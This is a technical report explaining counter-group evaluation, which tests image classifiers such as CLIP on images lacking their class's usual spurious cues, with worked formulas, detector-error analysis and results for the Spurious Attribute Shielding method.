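# Counter-group evaluation: testing image classifiers on images without their spurious cues

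## Image classifiers and the cues that accompany a class

Counter-group evaluation tests image classifiers, the programs that name what a photograph shows, on photographs without the usual surroundings. Photographs of the same thing tend to share their surroundings, such as snow around polar bears or sky around aeroplanes. A classifier can score well by relying on these surroundings, and its overall score does not show whether it has done so. Researchers therefore exclude the test photographs that show the usual surroundings and measure accuracy on the rest. Accuracy usually falls, and they commonly treat the size of the fall as a measure of how much the classifier depends on those surroundings.

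An image classifier scores a photograph against every class on a fixed list and returns the class with the highest score. The best-known list comes from the ImageNet challenge, an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had human annotators give each one a label from 1,000 categories. Entrants trained their programs on one set of labelled photographs and ran them on a second set whose labels the organisers withheld. The 2012 edition had 1.3 million training images and 100,000 test images.

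Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is the correct one. The competition mainly used a more forgiving measure, top-5 error, which *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines as the proportion of images whose true class is missing from the program's five best guesses. The winning entry's top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts a trained human at about 5%. These figures show that the programs can correctly label photographs of this kind, but not whether they do so by recognising the object or by using other parts of the photograph.

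### CLIP, with and without examples

The early ImageNet winners learned their 1,000 classes from labelled examples, whereas CLIP learned from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text and trained two networks together. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and the text encoder does the same for a piece of text. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs and adjusts both networks so that the vectors of the $N$ true pairs point in similar directions and those of the other $N^2 - N$ possible pairings do not. Other groups have since trained models in the same way on other collections, and "CLIP" now refers to the whole family.

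A model that can judge whether a caption fits a picture can also classify. The user writes one sentence per class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and the model picks the class whose sentence fits the picture best. In symbols, the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $y$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(s(\phi_I(x), \phi_L(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c} \exp\big(s(\phi_I(x), \phi_L(t_c))/\tau\big)}$$

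where $\phi_I$ and $\phi_L$ are the image and text encoders, $t_c$ is the sentence for class $c$, $s$ is the similarity between two vectors, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply a difference in similarity becomes a difference in probability. The sum in the denominator runs over all the classes on the list. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model has had no labelled examples for the task. The best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet this way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images.

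The image encoder produces one vector for the entire picture, so the formula does not separate the bear from the snow. If captions about polar bears mostly accompanied snowy pictures in the training data, snow can bring a picture's vector closer to the vector for "A photo of a polar bear." whether or not the bear is easy to make out.

Users who have some labelled images can adapt CLIP to their task. In the few-shot setting they have $k$ images per class, with $k$ often between 1 and 16. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to freeze the original CLIP and train a small number of additional parameters on those images. Some methods learn a replacement for the hand-written words around the class name (prompt learning), while others insert small trainable modules (adapters). In *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*, Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026)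 dispute practitioners' long-held view that retraining the entire model on so few images ruins it. Across 11 datasets, they found that full retraining with plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest standard training algorithm, beat representative lightweight methods. They attribute the earlier failures to Adam, a popular alternative.

A few labelled images may not be enough to distinguish a class from its usual surroundings. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP, which uses no labelled examples of the classes, did as well on average as a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors with four labelled images per class. On ImageNet, the classifier needed sixteen per class to match it. Their explanation is that a class name states the concept directly, whereas examples leave it to be inferred, and "a single image often contains many different visual concepts". If all sixteen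 photographs of mountain bikes were taken on forest tracks, for example, the label could refer to either the bike or the track.

### Core and spurious attributes

*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) supplied the terms "core attribute" and "spurious attribute". A core attribute is a visual feature that is always part of the object's definition. A spurious attribute is likely to occur with the object but is not part of it; the paper's example is the fingers in photographs of sticking plasters. This report calls spurious attributes "cues" for short.

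Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Black Sheep in the Herd*, took over the distinction for their work on few-shot CLIP, where they adapted models on 16 images per class. They ran into the problem through language. Several adaptation methods ask a large language model to describe each class and feed the descriptions into training. Asked what a mountain bike looks like, the language model listed wheels, a handle and a basket, but also trees and road. Wheels are core. Trees and road are cues, since a mountain bike in a garage is still a mountain bike. In the same way a computer mouse often lies beside a laptop, and water surrounds most fireboats. (The basket is an awkward case. Tian and colleagues count it as core, although hardly any mountain bike has one, and "always part of the object" is a stricter test than a basket can pass.)

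The word "spurious" is slightly misleading, because the correlation is real. Snow in a photograph is good evidence that the animal is a polar bear rather than a flamingo. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), explains that such correlations are called spurious because they tend to change when the data change. The survey assigns each image to a group $g = (y, a)$, where $y$ is its class and $a$ its spurious attribute, so (polar bear, snow) and (polar bear, grass) are two groups within one class.

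Spurious cues are common in standard data. Singla and Feizi took 232 ImageNet classes and, for each class, the five internal features that contributed most to one network's predictions of it. They showed crowd workers the images that activated each feature most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and asked whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote of five workers per feature, 160 of the 1,160 features were judged spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. A follow-up, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and found at least one spurious feature in 357 of them; in 15 classes, all five were spurious. These counts are rough, because they depend on the network that supplied the features and because five features per class will miss some cues.

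### Why an ordinary test set misses the problem

The standard way to test a classifier is to collect a large pool of images, split it at random, train on one part and test on the other. This can expose a classifier that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on cues that accompany a class, because those cues appear with the class about as often in the test part as in the training part.

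In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing useful about their shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels (moons are smaller than stars). All three score equally well on a test set from the same source, so testing on more such images cannot show which rule a network has learned.

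Training does not encourage the model to learn the intended rule either. The usual procedure minimises the average error over the training images. Ye and colleagues point out that a model trained this way will favour a cue that correlates strongly with the class and is easier to learn than the object.

Zero-shot CLIP might seem exempt, since it has no training split of the dataset in question. I doubt that helps much.

 

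The photographs in CLIP's training data and in ImageNet both came from the internet. People mostly photograph polar bears on snow, so polar bears appear mostly on snow in both datasets.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) made an early measurement on real photographs, using images from 20 camera traps in the American Southwest. A camera trap stays in one place and takes a picture when something warm or moving passes, so the background hardly changes between pictures. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures of 15 kinds of animal from ten of the locations, then tested it on pictures the same cameras had taken on other days and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training. Top-1 error was 19.06% at the familiar locations and 41.04% at the new ones. The mix of species was similar in both tests, so it probably does not explain the difference.

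Beery and colleagues repeated the experiment on images cropped to the animals, and the error was 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping cut the difference from about 22 percentage points to about 11, which is consistent with the classifier relying partly on background, but the error still more than doubled at new locations. The experiment shows convincingly that testing at familiar locations overstates how well a classifier works elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about any single cue, because crops keep a little of the background and new locations also differ in camera, lighting and viewing angle.

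The same work is the source of the often-repeated cow-on-the-beach example. Beery and colleagues ran three photographs of cows through a commercial tagging service. It returned "cow" with 0.99 confidence for an alpine pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five tags for either of two seaside pictures. They offered this as an anecdote, and three pictures are too few to show more. The camera-trap finding has had more lasting use in research. *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset* (2019) noted that most earlier systems for labelling such images had used the same camera locations for training and testing, and it made new locations the focus of its competition. Researchers still use the 2018 images to test recognition in new places. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with pictures from the African savanna to test recognition across continents.

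### The counter group

Beery and colleagues needed photographs from new places. An easier method is to use photographs in which the usual cue is missing. Unlike the cues in the stars and moons example, cues in natural photographs are seldom perfect. A test set of any size therefore includes exceptions, such as the mountain bike in a garage, but they are too few to affect the average much. A counter group consists of those exceptions, scored separately. Tian and colleagues make one by removing the images that resemble a class's known cues from an existing test set. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, instead sorted new wildlife photographs by background, giving each class a common group on a usual background and a counter group on a less usual one. In their opening example, a zero-shot CLIP model choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet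 class names correctly identified 97.62% of polar bears on snow and 70.91% of those on grass. The gap is 26.71 percentage points, and the error rate was about twelve times as high on grass.

Wang and colleagues hold that comparing two such groups measures how much a model relies on spurious features. The two polar bear groups show the same animal and are tested with the same list of class names, but only one has snow. They also contain different photographs of different bears, so they may differ in more than the snow. It is therefore unclear how much of the 26.71-point difference comes from the model's reliance on snow and how much from other differences between the photographs.

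## How a counter group is built

To build a counter group, researchers list the cues of each class, look for them in the test images, and remove the images that show them. They have to do this class by class, because a cue for one class can be the object itself in another. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) give the example of flowers, which are a cue for the monarch butterfly but a core attribute of the daisy. Removing every image with flowers would leave hardly any daisies to test. Of the spurious features the team found in ImageNet, 63.8% were core features of some other class.

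### Listing cues by hand

It is hard to guess which cues matter for hundreds of classes, so Singla and Feizi started from the features that a network had already learned. They used a network with adversarial training, which means that its training images included small alterations designed to mislead it. The internal features of such networks tend to correspond to things a person can recognise. This one had 2,048 features in its second-to-last layer, far too many to inspect for every class. Singla and Feizi ranked them by

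$$IV_{i,j} = \bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{i,j}$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the average activation of feature $j$ over the training images that the network assigned to class $i$, and $w_{i,j}$ is the weight that links the feature to the score of that class. The five features with the highest values went to the crowd workers.

For each feature, the workers saw five images highlighted with heatmaps. A heatmap sometimes covers two things, such as a cougar and some wires. In these cases the workers also saw a "feature attack", a version of the image that a program had altered to increase the feature's activation. This exaggerates whatever the feature responds to, which in the cougar picture appeared to be the wires.

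Singla and Feizi then extended the labels to images that no worker had seen. For each feature, they took the 65 images with the highest activation from the class's training set, about 5% of the class. They showed new workers the top five and bottom five of these and asked whether the heatmaps focused on the same thing. Most workers said yes for 152 of the 160 spurious features, so high activation is a fairly good sign that the cue is present. But a counter group needs images without the cue, and this check did not cover images with low activation.

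Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes with much less labour. For each class, they computed the main patterns of variation among its training images and showed a labeller ten of them, each with five photographs, heatmaps and a synthetic image that exaggerated the pattern. Labelling took about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours in total. The labeller marked 337 patterns as spurious, and a second labeller's check reduced them to 322, in 233 classes.

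Wang, Moayeri and colleagues report 630 spurious features in the extended version of Singla and Feizi's labels, which lists cues for 357 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues' list differs partly because they looked for cues strong enough to produce the class name on their own, as when a network labels a bird feeder "hummingbird" with no bird in the picture. The choice of list greatly affects a counter group, because a class with no listed cues loses no images. With either list, most ImageNet classes would keep all their images.

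Both lists may omit some kinds of cue. Singla and Feizi warn that heatmaps may not work for cues without a location in the picture, such as a person's gender.

### Spurious Attribute Probing

Tian and colleagues automated the listing with a procedure they call Spurious Attribute Probing. It needs some training images of each class and a multimodal language model, one that accepts images as well as text. They used GPT-4V.

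For each image, Tian and colleagues ask the model three things, using several wordings of each question: what is visible in the photo, whether each of the listed objects is part of the class object, and what the class object looks like in detail. The answers to the first two questions give the non-core attributes, and the answer to the third gives the core ones. The answers range from one word to a whole paragraph, and the model sometimes refuses to answer, so a simple text filter keeps bulleted answers of a suitable length. When two attributes are nearly the same, such as "ice surface" and "glacier", they typically keep one at random.

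The procedure needs pictures because cues depend on the dataset. Vehicles may appear on a highway in one dataset and in a parking lot in another, and a language model cannot infer which from the name "vehicle" alone. When Tian and colleagues told a text-only model to concentrate on the object itself, the share of spurious attributes in its descriptions fell only from 6.06% to 5.76%.

A photo also contains things that are there by chance. To separate these from cues, Tian and colleagues train a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that has to reach its decision through a list of named attributes. They turn all $N$ attributes, from every class, into vectors and stack these as the rows of a matrix $\mathcal{E}$. The model first compares the image vector with each attribute vector, which gives $N$ scores, and then combines the scores into a probability for each class:

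$$g(x) = \phi_I(x)\,\mathcal{E}^{\top}, \qquad P(\cdot \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(g(x)\,W^{\top}\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $W$, which has one row per class and one column per attribute, until the predictions fit the labels. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the weight of attribute $j$ in predicting class $i$. A high weight for a non-core attribute suggests that it correlates strongly with the class, while a low weight suggests that the two appear together by coincidence.

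The dividing line is different for each class. Tian and colleagues set it at the lowest weight of any core attribute:

$$\gamma_i = \min_{j \,\in\, \text{core}(i)} W_{ij}, \qquad \text{cues}(i) = \{\, j \in \text{non-core}(i) : W_{ij} \ge \gamma_i \,\}$$

For the mountain bike, the procedure returned four cues: trees, road, mountain and swamp. Tian and colleagues do not give the individual weights, so this example uses invented ones to show how the rule works. Suppose the core attributes are wheels (0.70), handlebar (0.50) and pedals (0.30), and the non-core ones are road (0.85), trees (0.80) and a backpack (0.20). The threshold is 0.30, the weight of the pedals. Road and trees are above it and count as cues, while the backpack is below it and counts as coincidence.

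If the multimodal model had also listed the rare basket as core, with a weight of only 0.10, the threshold would have dropped to 0.10 and the backpack would have become a cue. One poorly chosen core attribute can therefore turn nearly everything else in the photographs into a cue, and the filter would then remove images unnecessarily.

The weights are also less reliable than they look. Trees and road tend to appear in the same photographs, so training can shift weight from one to the other with little effect on the predictions. The weights also describe the bottleneck model, while the counter group will test the adapted CLIP model.

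Tian and colleagues report that the four mountain bike cues had an average weight of 74.81%, compared with 43.02% for all the attributes generated for the class. They take such differences as evidence that CLIP is biased towards cues. Part of the difference comes from the selection rule, which admits a non-core attribute as a cue only if its weight is high enough.

Their other checks are indirect. They compared the adaptive threshold with six fixed ones by training few-shot models with the resulting cues. The adaptive threshold gave a combined accuracy of 80.38% on familiar and new classes, and the best fixed one gave 79.81%. They also compared the procedure with their own hand labels, made from five images per class with help from heatmaps, Wikipedia and ChatGPT. Removing the automatically identified attributes from a training method improved its accuracy on altered versions of ImageNet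 about as much as removing the hand-labelled ones, and sometimes more. These results show that the lists are useful for training, but not how many cues they miss. Each missed cue leaves images in the counter group that should have been removed.

### Detecting the cues in the test images

With the list ready, someone or something has to decide which test images show a cue. Tian and colleagues removed the images with "high semantic similarity" to the cues of their class. The usual measure is the one CLIP uses for class names, applied here to the name of the cue. A filter of this kind keeps image $x$ of class $i$ only if

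$$\max_{a \,\in\, \text{cues}(i)} s\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_L(a)\big) < t$$

for some threshold $t$. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the threshold, the encoder used for the filter, or the number of images left in each subset. This is a serious omission, since a lower threshold gives a smaller and probably cleaner counter group, and the measured accuracy can change with it.

The appendix gives the share of images with at least one cue: 62.48% in ImageNet, 73.54% in OxfordPets (cat and dog breeds) and 47.97% in FGVCAircraft (aircraft models). If the same filter produced these figures and they apply to the test sets, the counter groups contain roughly 38%, 26% and 52% of the test images. The paper does not confirm either assumption.

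Similarity is easy to compute and works for any cue with a name, but the score has no natural cutoff between "absent" and "present". The score depends on the wording of the cue and on everything else in the picture, so a threshold that suits "snow" may be wrong for "fork".

Manual labelling avoids the threshold, but people still have to decide what counts as the cue being present. Neuhaus and colleagues found a bird feeder in 15% of the hummingbird training images and part of a feeder in another 15%. Whether the images with partial feeders stay in the counter group depends on how the cue is defined. The larger problem is the amount of labelling, since a test set of 50,000 images with four cues per class requires 200,000 judgements.

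Some datasets already have object annotations. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, has outlines for objects in 80 categories, so a researcher could use the annotations alone to find images with a laptop but no mouse. This works only if the cue is one of the 80 categories and the annotators were thorough. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) excludes keyboards, dining tables and sports balls from part of its analysis because they often appear in COCO without an annotation, which makes a missing keyboard label poor evidence that an image has no keyboard.

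Other annotations mark only the main object. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) uses a bounding box, a rectangle around the object, to separate the object from its surroundings. The method deletes one small patch of the image at a time and compares how much the patches inside and outside the box affect the prediction. This locates the surrounding patches that influence the prediction but doesn't identify what they show. When building a counter group, a box could restrict the search for cues to the area around the object. It would help little where the box covers almost the whole picture, and the box can also enclose some background, such as the road behind a bicycle's wheels.

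An object detector that accepts text can search for named cues directly. Hosseini and colleagues had GPT-4 propose 32 cues for each class, then removed those that a detector would struggle to find, such as sunlight, and those that were really part of the object, such as a laptop's screen. The detector, OWLv2, draws boxes around whatever matches a cue's name and gives each box a confidence score. The highest of these is the image's score for that cue. Human annotators agreed with the detector on 93% of sampled COCO images and 90% of sampled ImageNet images. But those samples came from the top and bottom of the ranking, where the cue is either obvious or absent. A filter must also classify the images in between, where it will probably make more mistakes.

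The remaining option is to ask a multimodal language model whether the cue is in the picture. Such models also rely on spurious cues, which is the weakness the counter group is supposed to measure. Hosseini and colleagues tested Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, on COCO. When an object was absent, the model still reported it in 6.8% of images that showed its usual companion and in 0.3% of images that did not. When the object was present, the model found it in 96.9% of images with the companion and 86.4% of images without. They picked the most influential companion for each class, so typical differences will be smaller. Lorries usually appear with roads, so a model that checks pictures of lorries for roads may report roads that are not there. The filter would then remove images that belong in the counter group.

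### What detector errors do to the result

Suppose 60% of the test images carry a cue. The detector removes 90% of these and wrongly removes 10% of the images without the cue. Out of 100 images, 42 remain, 6 with the cue and 36 without it, so 14% of the counter group still carries the cue. If the classifier's true accuracy is 90% with the cue and 60% without it, its accuracy on the counter group is 64.3% instead of 60%.

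In general, let $p$ be the cue prevalence, $r$ the share of cue images that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of clean images that it wrongly removes. The contaminated share of the counter group is

$$q = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

and the measured accuracy is $(1-q)A_0 + qA_1$, where $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the true accuracies without and with the cue. Missed cues do most of the damage. With no wrong removals at all, contamination in the example would fall only from 14.3% to 13.0%. With a detector that catches 99% of the cue images, it would fall to 1.6%.

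The same detector does worse on classes whose cue is more common. The table varies only the cue's prevalence and keeps the example's error rates and true accuracies. Both gaps are in percentage points, relative to the full test set.

| Cue prevalence | Counter group still carrying the cue | Measured accuracy | Gap with a perfect detector | Gap with this detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6.9% | 62.1% | 12.0 | 9.9 |
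| 60% | 14.3% | 64.3% | 18.0 | 13.7 |
| 75% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 22.5 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 27.0 | 12.0 |

At 90% prevalence, half of the supposedly clean images still show the cue, and the measured gap is smaller than at 60% even though the true gap is much larger. Random errors of this kind always shrink a positive gap, and they shrink it most for classes that nearly always appear with their cue, which are the ones a researcher most wants to test.

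A modest amount of hand-checking can correct for this. The researcher labels a random sample of the kept images and another of the removed images to estimate the share of each set that carries the cue. In the example, these shares are 14.3% and 93.1%, and the classifier's accuracies on the two sets are 64.3% and 87.9%. Each accuracy is a weighted average of $A_0$ and $A_1$, with weights set by these shares, so solving the two equations gives $A_0 = 60\%$ and $A_1 = 90\%$.

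The images a detector gets wrong often differ in other ways from the ones it gets right, although the correction assumes they do not. An image's similarity to "sky" is likely to be highest when sky fills the frame, and the aeroplane is usually small in such pictures. A similarity filter would remove these pictures first and keep close-ups with a strip of sky along the top, so the counter group would have larger aeroplanes as well as less sky. A filter for "mouse" in laptop pictures could have a similar effect, since a wide shot of a desk is more likely to include the mouse.

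Filtering can also change how many objects the pictures contain. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues looked at the five ImageNet classes where models did worst on images with strong cues relative to images with weak ones. In these classes, 80% of the validation images with the strongest cues contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. One such class is "car wheel", whose cue is the body of the car. A picture of a whole car is a poor test of whether a classifier knows the label "car wheel", so removing such pictures makes the task easier for a reason unrelated to reliance on the cue. Evaluators need to check separately whether the remaining images are harder or easier overall.

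### Filters that share an encoder with the tested model

A similarity filter needs an image encoder, and CLIP's is the obvious choice. When the tested classifier is also CLIP, the filter and the classifier use the same vector for each image.

One advantage of this is that contamination can do less harm than the formula suggests. If the snow in a photograph hardly affects the vector, the filter may keep the photograph by mistake, but the snow also gives the classifier little help.

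The disadvantage is probably more serious. Because "snow" and "polar bear" often occur together in captions, their text vectors may point in similar directions. The snow vector can then be split into a part along the bear vector and a remainder $u$ at right angles to it:

$$v_{\text{snow}} = a\,v_{\text{bear}} + u, \qquad \phi_I(x)\cdot v_{\text{snow}} = a\,\phi_I(x)\cdot v_{\text{bear}} + \phi_I(x)\cdot u$$

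If $a$ is positive, a picture scores higher for "snow" just because it matches "polar bear" well, so a clear photograph of a bear on grass could exceed the threshold with no snow in it. The filter would then tend to remove pictures that the classifier is likely to get right, and accuracy on the counter group would fall even if the classifier made no use of snow. This is a milder form of choosing test images because the model fails on them. It happens only if "snow" is closer to "polar bear" than to the rival class names, since the classifier picks the best match.

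Tian and colleagues do not name the encoder their filter uses, so it is unclear whether this affects their counter groups. Their cue lists do depend on the family of models being tested, because the concept bottleneck model scores attributes with CLIP's image encoder.

The simplest precaution is to detect the cues with an unrelated model. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues sorted images with one adversarially trained network and then tested 89 models on them. For each model, they measured the gap in each class between images with strong and weak cues. These gaps had an average correlation of 0.69 between models, so cues found with one network are mostly relevant to others too. A multimodal language model may not be independent, because some use a CLIP encoder to process images. A researcher can also repeat the filtering with two or three encoders and check whether the gap stays about the same.

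### Classes that shrink or disappear

Filtering removes more images from some classes than others. The public ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing, has 50 images per class. If 62.48% of the set's images contain a cue, an average of about 19 per class remain. A class has two images left if 96% of its images contain the cue, and none if they all do.

Accuracy estimates for small classes are unreliable. With 19 images and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so a gap for one class is weak evidence unless it is very large. An average over hundreds of classes is much more reliable, but it requires deciding how to weight them.

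Suppose a test set has two classes with 100 images each, and a classifier unaffected by the cues is right on 95% of class A and 65% of class B. Its accuracy on the full test set is 80%. If 90% of class A and 10% of class B carry a cue, a perfect filter leaves 10 images of A and 90 of B, and accuracy on this counter group is 68%. The 12-point gap is entirely a composition effect, because the counter group has a larger share of images from the harder class. Averaging the accuracies of the two classes, instead of pooling the images, gives 80% on both sets and removes the gap.

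Averaging by class does not work for a class with no images left in the counter group, because its accuracy there is undefined. The researcher has to leave that class out of the comparison set as well, so that both averages cover the same classes. Its name can stay on the list of possible answers if it stays there for both sets.

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues avoid the problem by ranking images instead of applying a threshold. For each class, they put the activations of its spurious features on a common scale, average them for each image, and sort the images by the result. They then compare accuracy on the ten highest and ten lowest images of each class, so every class contributes the same number of images. The drawback is that the lowest-ranked images may still show the cue. If 48 of a class's 50 images show it, at least eight of the bottom ten do too.

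### What others need to rebuild the subset

The list of retained image files is the most useful thing a researcher can publish, because it is small and lets others test new models on exactly the same images. To apply the method to another dataset, they also need the procedure used to select the images.

For the listing step, the description should include the cues of every class as well as the prompts that produced them. The prompts alone are not enough to reproduce the cues, because a multimodal model's answers vary from run to run and Tian and colleagues choose among near-duplicates at random. The choice of model also matters. When they replaced GPT-4V with BLIP-2, an older open model, the cues were too broad and the benefit for training was smaller. The description should also give the number of images shown to the model, although in their experiments the benefit levelled off at about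 16 per class.

A paper should describe the detection step by giving the detector and its version, the wording of each cue, the threshold, and how the researcher chose that threshold, including whether they looked at the tested model's accuracy. Results at several thresholds would be better than results at one, since they show how much the gap depends on the threshold. Checking a sample of kept and removed images by hand gives the two error rates, preferably for each cue, because a detector that works well for snow may be poor at finding forks.

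The paper should also state how many images remain in each class, which classes it dropped, and whether it averages accuracy over images or over classes.

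## What the gap measures

Researchers report the fall in accuracy in two ways. Tian and colleagues subtract counter-group accuracy from accuracy on the full test set (the full-set gap). Wang and colleagues, who built CounterAnimal, subtract it from common-group accuracy (the common-group gap).

The common-group gap and the full-set gap can differ widely for the same classifier and the same photographs. CounterAnimal has 7,174 photographs in its common groups and 5,926 in its counter groups. One small CLIP model scores 67.13% on the common groups and 36.95% on the counter groups, a common-group gap of 30.18 percentage points. If all 13,100 photographs formed a single test set, the model's accuracy would be about 53.5%, and its full-set gap would be only 16.5 points.

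### The effect of cue prevalence

Suppose a test set has $n$ images and the filter removes a share $p$ of them. The classifier's correct answers on the full set are those on the removed images plus those on the counter group:

$$n A_{\text{test}} = np\,A_{\text{cue}} + n(1-p)\,A_{\text{counter}}$$

where $A_{\text{cue}}$ is accuracy on the removed images. Dividing by $n$ and subtracting $A_{\text{counter}}$ gives

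$$A_{\text{test}} - A_{\text{counter}} = p\,(A_{\text{cue}} - A_{\text{counter}})$$

The full-set gap is therefore the difference in accuracy between images with and without the cue, multiplied by $p$, the share of images that have it. This formula is exact when accuracy is pooled over images, even if the filter makes mistakes, provided $p$ is the share the filter removed. If a study averages accuracy over classes, the formula holds within each class, using that class's own $p$.

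The CLIP model was 26.71 points less accurate on polar bears photographed on grass than on those photographed on snow. If 90% of the bears in a test set were on snow and the rest on grass, the full-set gap (accuracy on all the images minus accuracy on the grass images) would be 24.0 points. It would be 13.4 points with half on snow and 5.3 with 20% on snow. The model is the same in all three cases, but the last gap could suggest that snow has little effect on its accuracy.

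Full-set gaps from different datasets are hard to compare for the same reason. Across the 11 datasets that Tian and colleagues examined, the share of images with at least one cue ranges from 42.68% in DTD, a collection of textures, to 73.54% in OxfordPets. If a classifier were 20 points less accurate without a cue on both datasets, its full-set gap would be 8.5 points on DTD and 14.7 on OxfordPets.

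Dividing the full-set gap by $p$ removes this effect and gives $A_{\text{cue}} - A_{\text{counter}}$. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues report this difference directly and call it the spurious gap. Hosseini and colleagues use the same name for multimodal language models. In one of their examples, Llama-3.2 recognised a fire hydrant in 96% of street scenes but in 83% of pictures with unusual settings, such as a warehouse. That 13-point difference does not depend on how many hydrant pictures show a street.

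A small average gap across classes can still hide large effects in individual classes, because negative gaps in some classes cancel positive gaps in others. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues trace the negative gaps to cues that are more strongly associated with another class and so bias the classifier towards the wrong answer.

### Spurious Attribute Shielding

Tian and colleagues used counter groups to test Spurious Attribute Shielding (SAS), their repair for few-shot CLIP. SAS trains the model to distinguish each class from its spurious cues. If trees are a cue for the mountain bike, the model has to learn to label a picture of trees alone as "trees" and a picture of a bike among trees as "mountain bike".

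The repair starts from the cue lists that Spurious Attribute Probing produces. For every cue, Tian and colleagues create an extra class, a "pseudo category", with 16 images of the cue. They ask ChatGPT for five descriptions of the cue, generate images from these with Stable Diffusion, and keep the images that match the cue best, because an image with other things in it could teach the model a new cue. When they retrieved images from LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned web images, the best match for a snowy forest also contained a tent and a bag. Generated images gave better results than retrieved ones with four of the five adaptation methods they compared.

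Training then adds a second task to the usual one. For class $c$ with pseudo categories $J_c$, the model sees images of the class and of its cues, and chooses only among those names. The extra loss, a quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pse}} = -\sum_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\, \log \frac{\exp\big(s(\phi_I(x), \phi_L(t_y))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j \in J_c \cup \{c\}} \exp\big(s(\phi_I(x), \phi_L(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

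where $D_c$ holds the images of class $c$ and of its cues, each with its label $y$. The fraction is CLIP's usual class probability with a much shorter list of answers. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{pse}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra task. A value of about 2 worked best on average. Larger values began to hurt accuracy on the classes the model was trained on.

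### Results with and without the repair

The main counter-group experiment used three methods of adapting CLIP. PromptSRC learns new prompt words but keeps them close to CLIP's original text features. TCP feeds information about each class name into the learned prompt. CPL adds visual attributes chosen from a fixed vocabulary. Tian and colleagues trained each method with and without SAS and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without and then with SAS, and the resulting full-set gap in percentage points.

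| Dataset | Method | Full test set | Counter group | Full-set gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | PromptSRC | 72.46 → 73.82 | 63.06 → 68.55 | 9.40 → 5.27 |
| ImageNet | TCP | 71.54 → 72.81 | 60.17 → 64.50 | 11.37 → 8.31 |
| ImageNet | CPL | 69.08 → 70.15 | 64.75 → 67.98 | 4.33 → 2.17 |
| OxfordPets | PromptSRC | 87.51 → 88.27 | 74.08 → 77.17 | 13.43 → 11.10 |
| OxfordPets | TCP | 89.11 → 89.86 | 72.84 → 76.14 | 16.27 → 13.72 |
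| OxfordPets | CPL | 90.32 → 90.12 | 79.91 → 83.45 | 10.41 → 6.67 |
| FGVCAircraft | PromptSRC | 39.72 → 39.54 | 21.35 → 26.43 | 18.37 → 13.11 |
| FGVCAircraft | TCP | 38.30 → 39.23 | 23.61 → 28.44 | 14.69 → 10.79 |
| FGVCAircraft | CPL | 40.43 → 40.64 | 27.65 → 32.12 | 12.78 → 8.52 |

SAS raised accuracy on the counter group in all nine comparisons, by 3.1 to 5.5 points. On the full test set, the change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 1.4, and all nine gaps shrank.

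Comparisons of these gaps across datasets depend on how common the cues are in each. Unrepaired TCP has a larger gap on OxfordPets (16.27 points) than on FGVCAircraft (14.69), which suggests that it depends more on cues when naming cats and dogs. But if the reported cue shares apply to the test sets, dividing the gaps by them reverses the order, giving 22.1 points for OxfordPets and 30.6 for FGVCAircraft.

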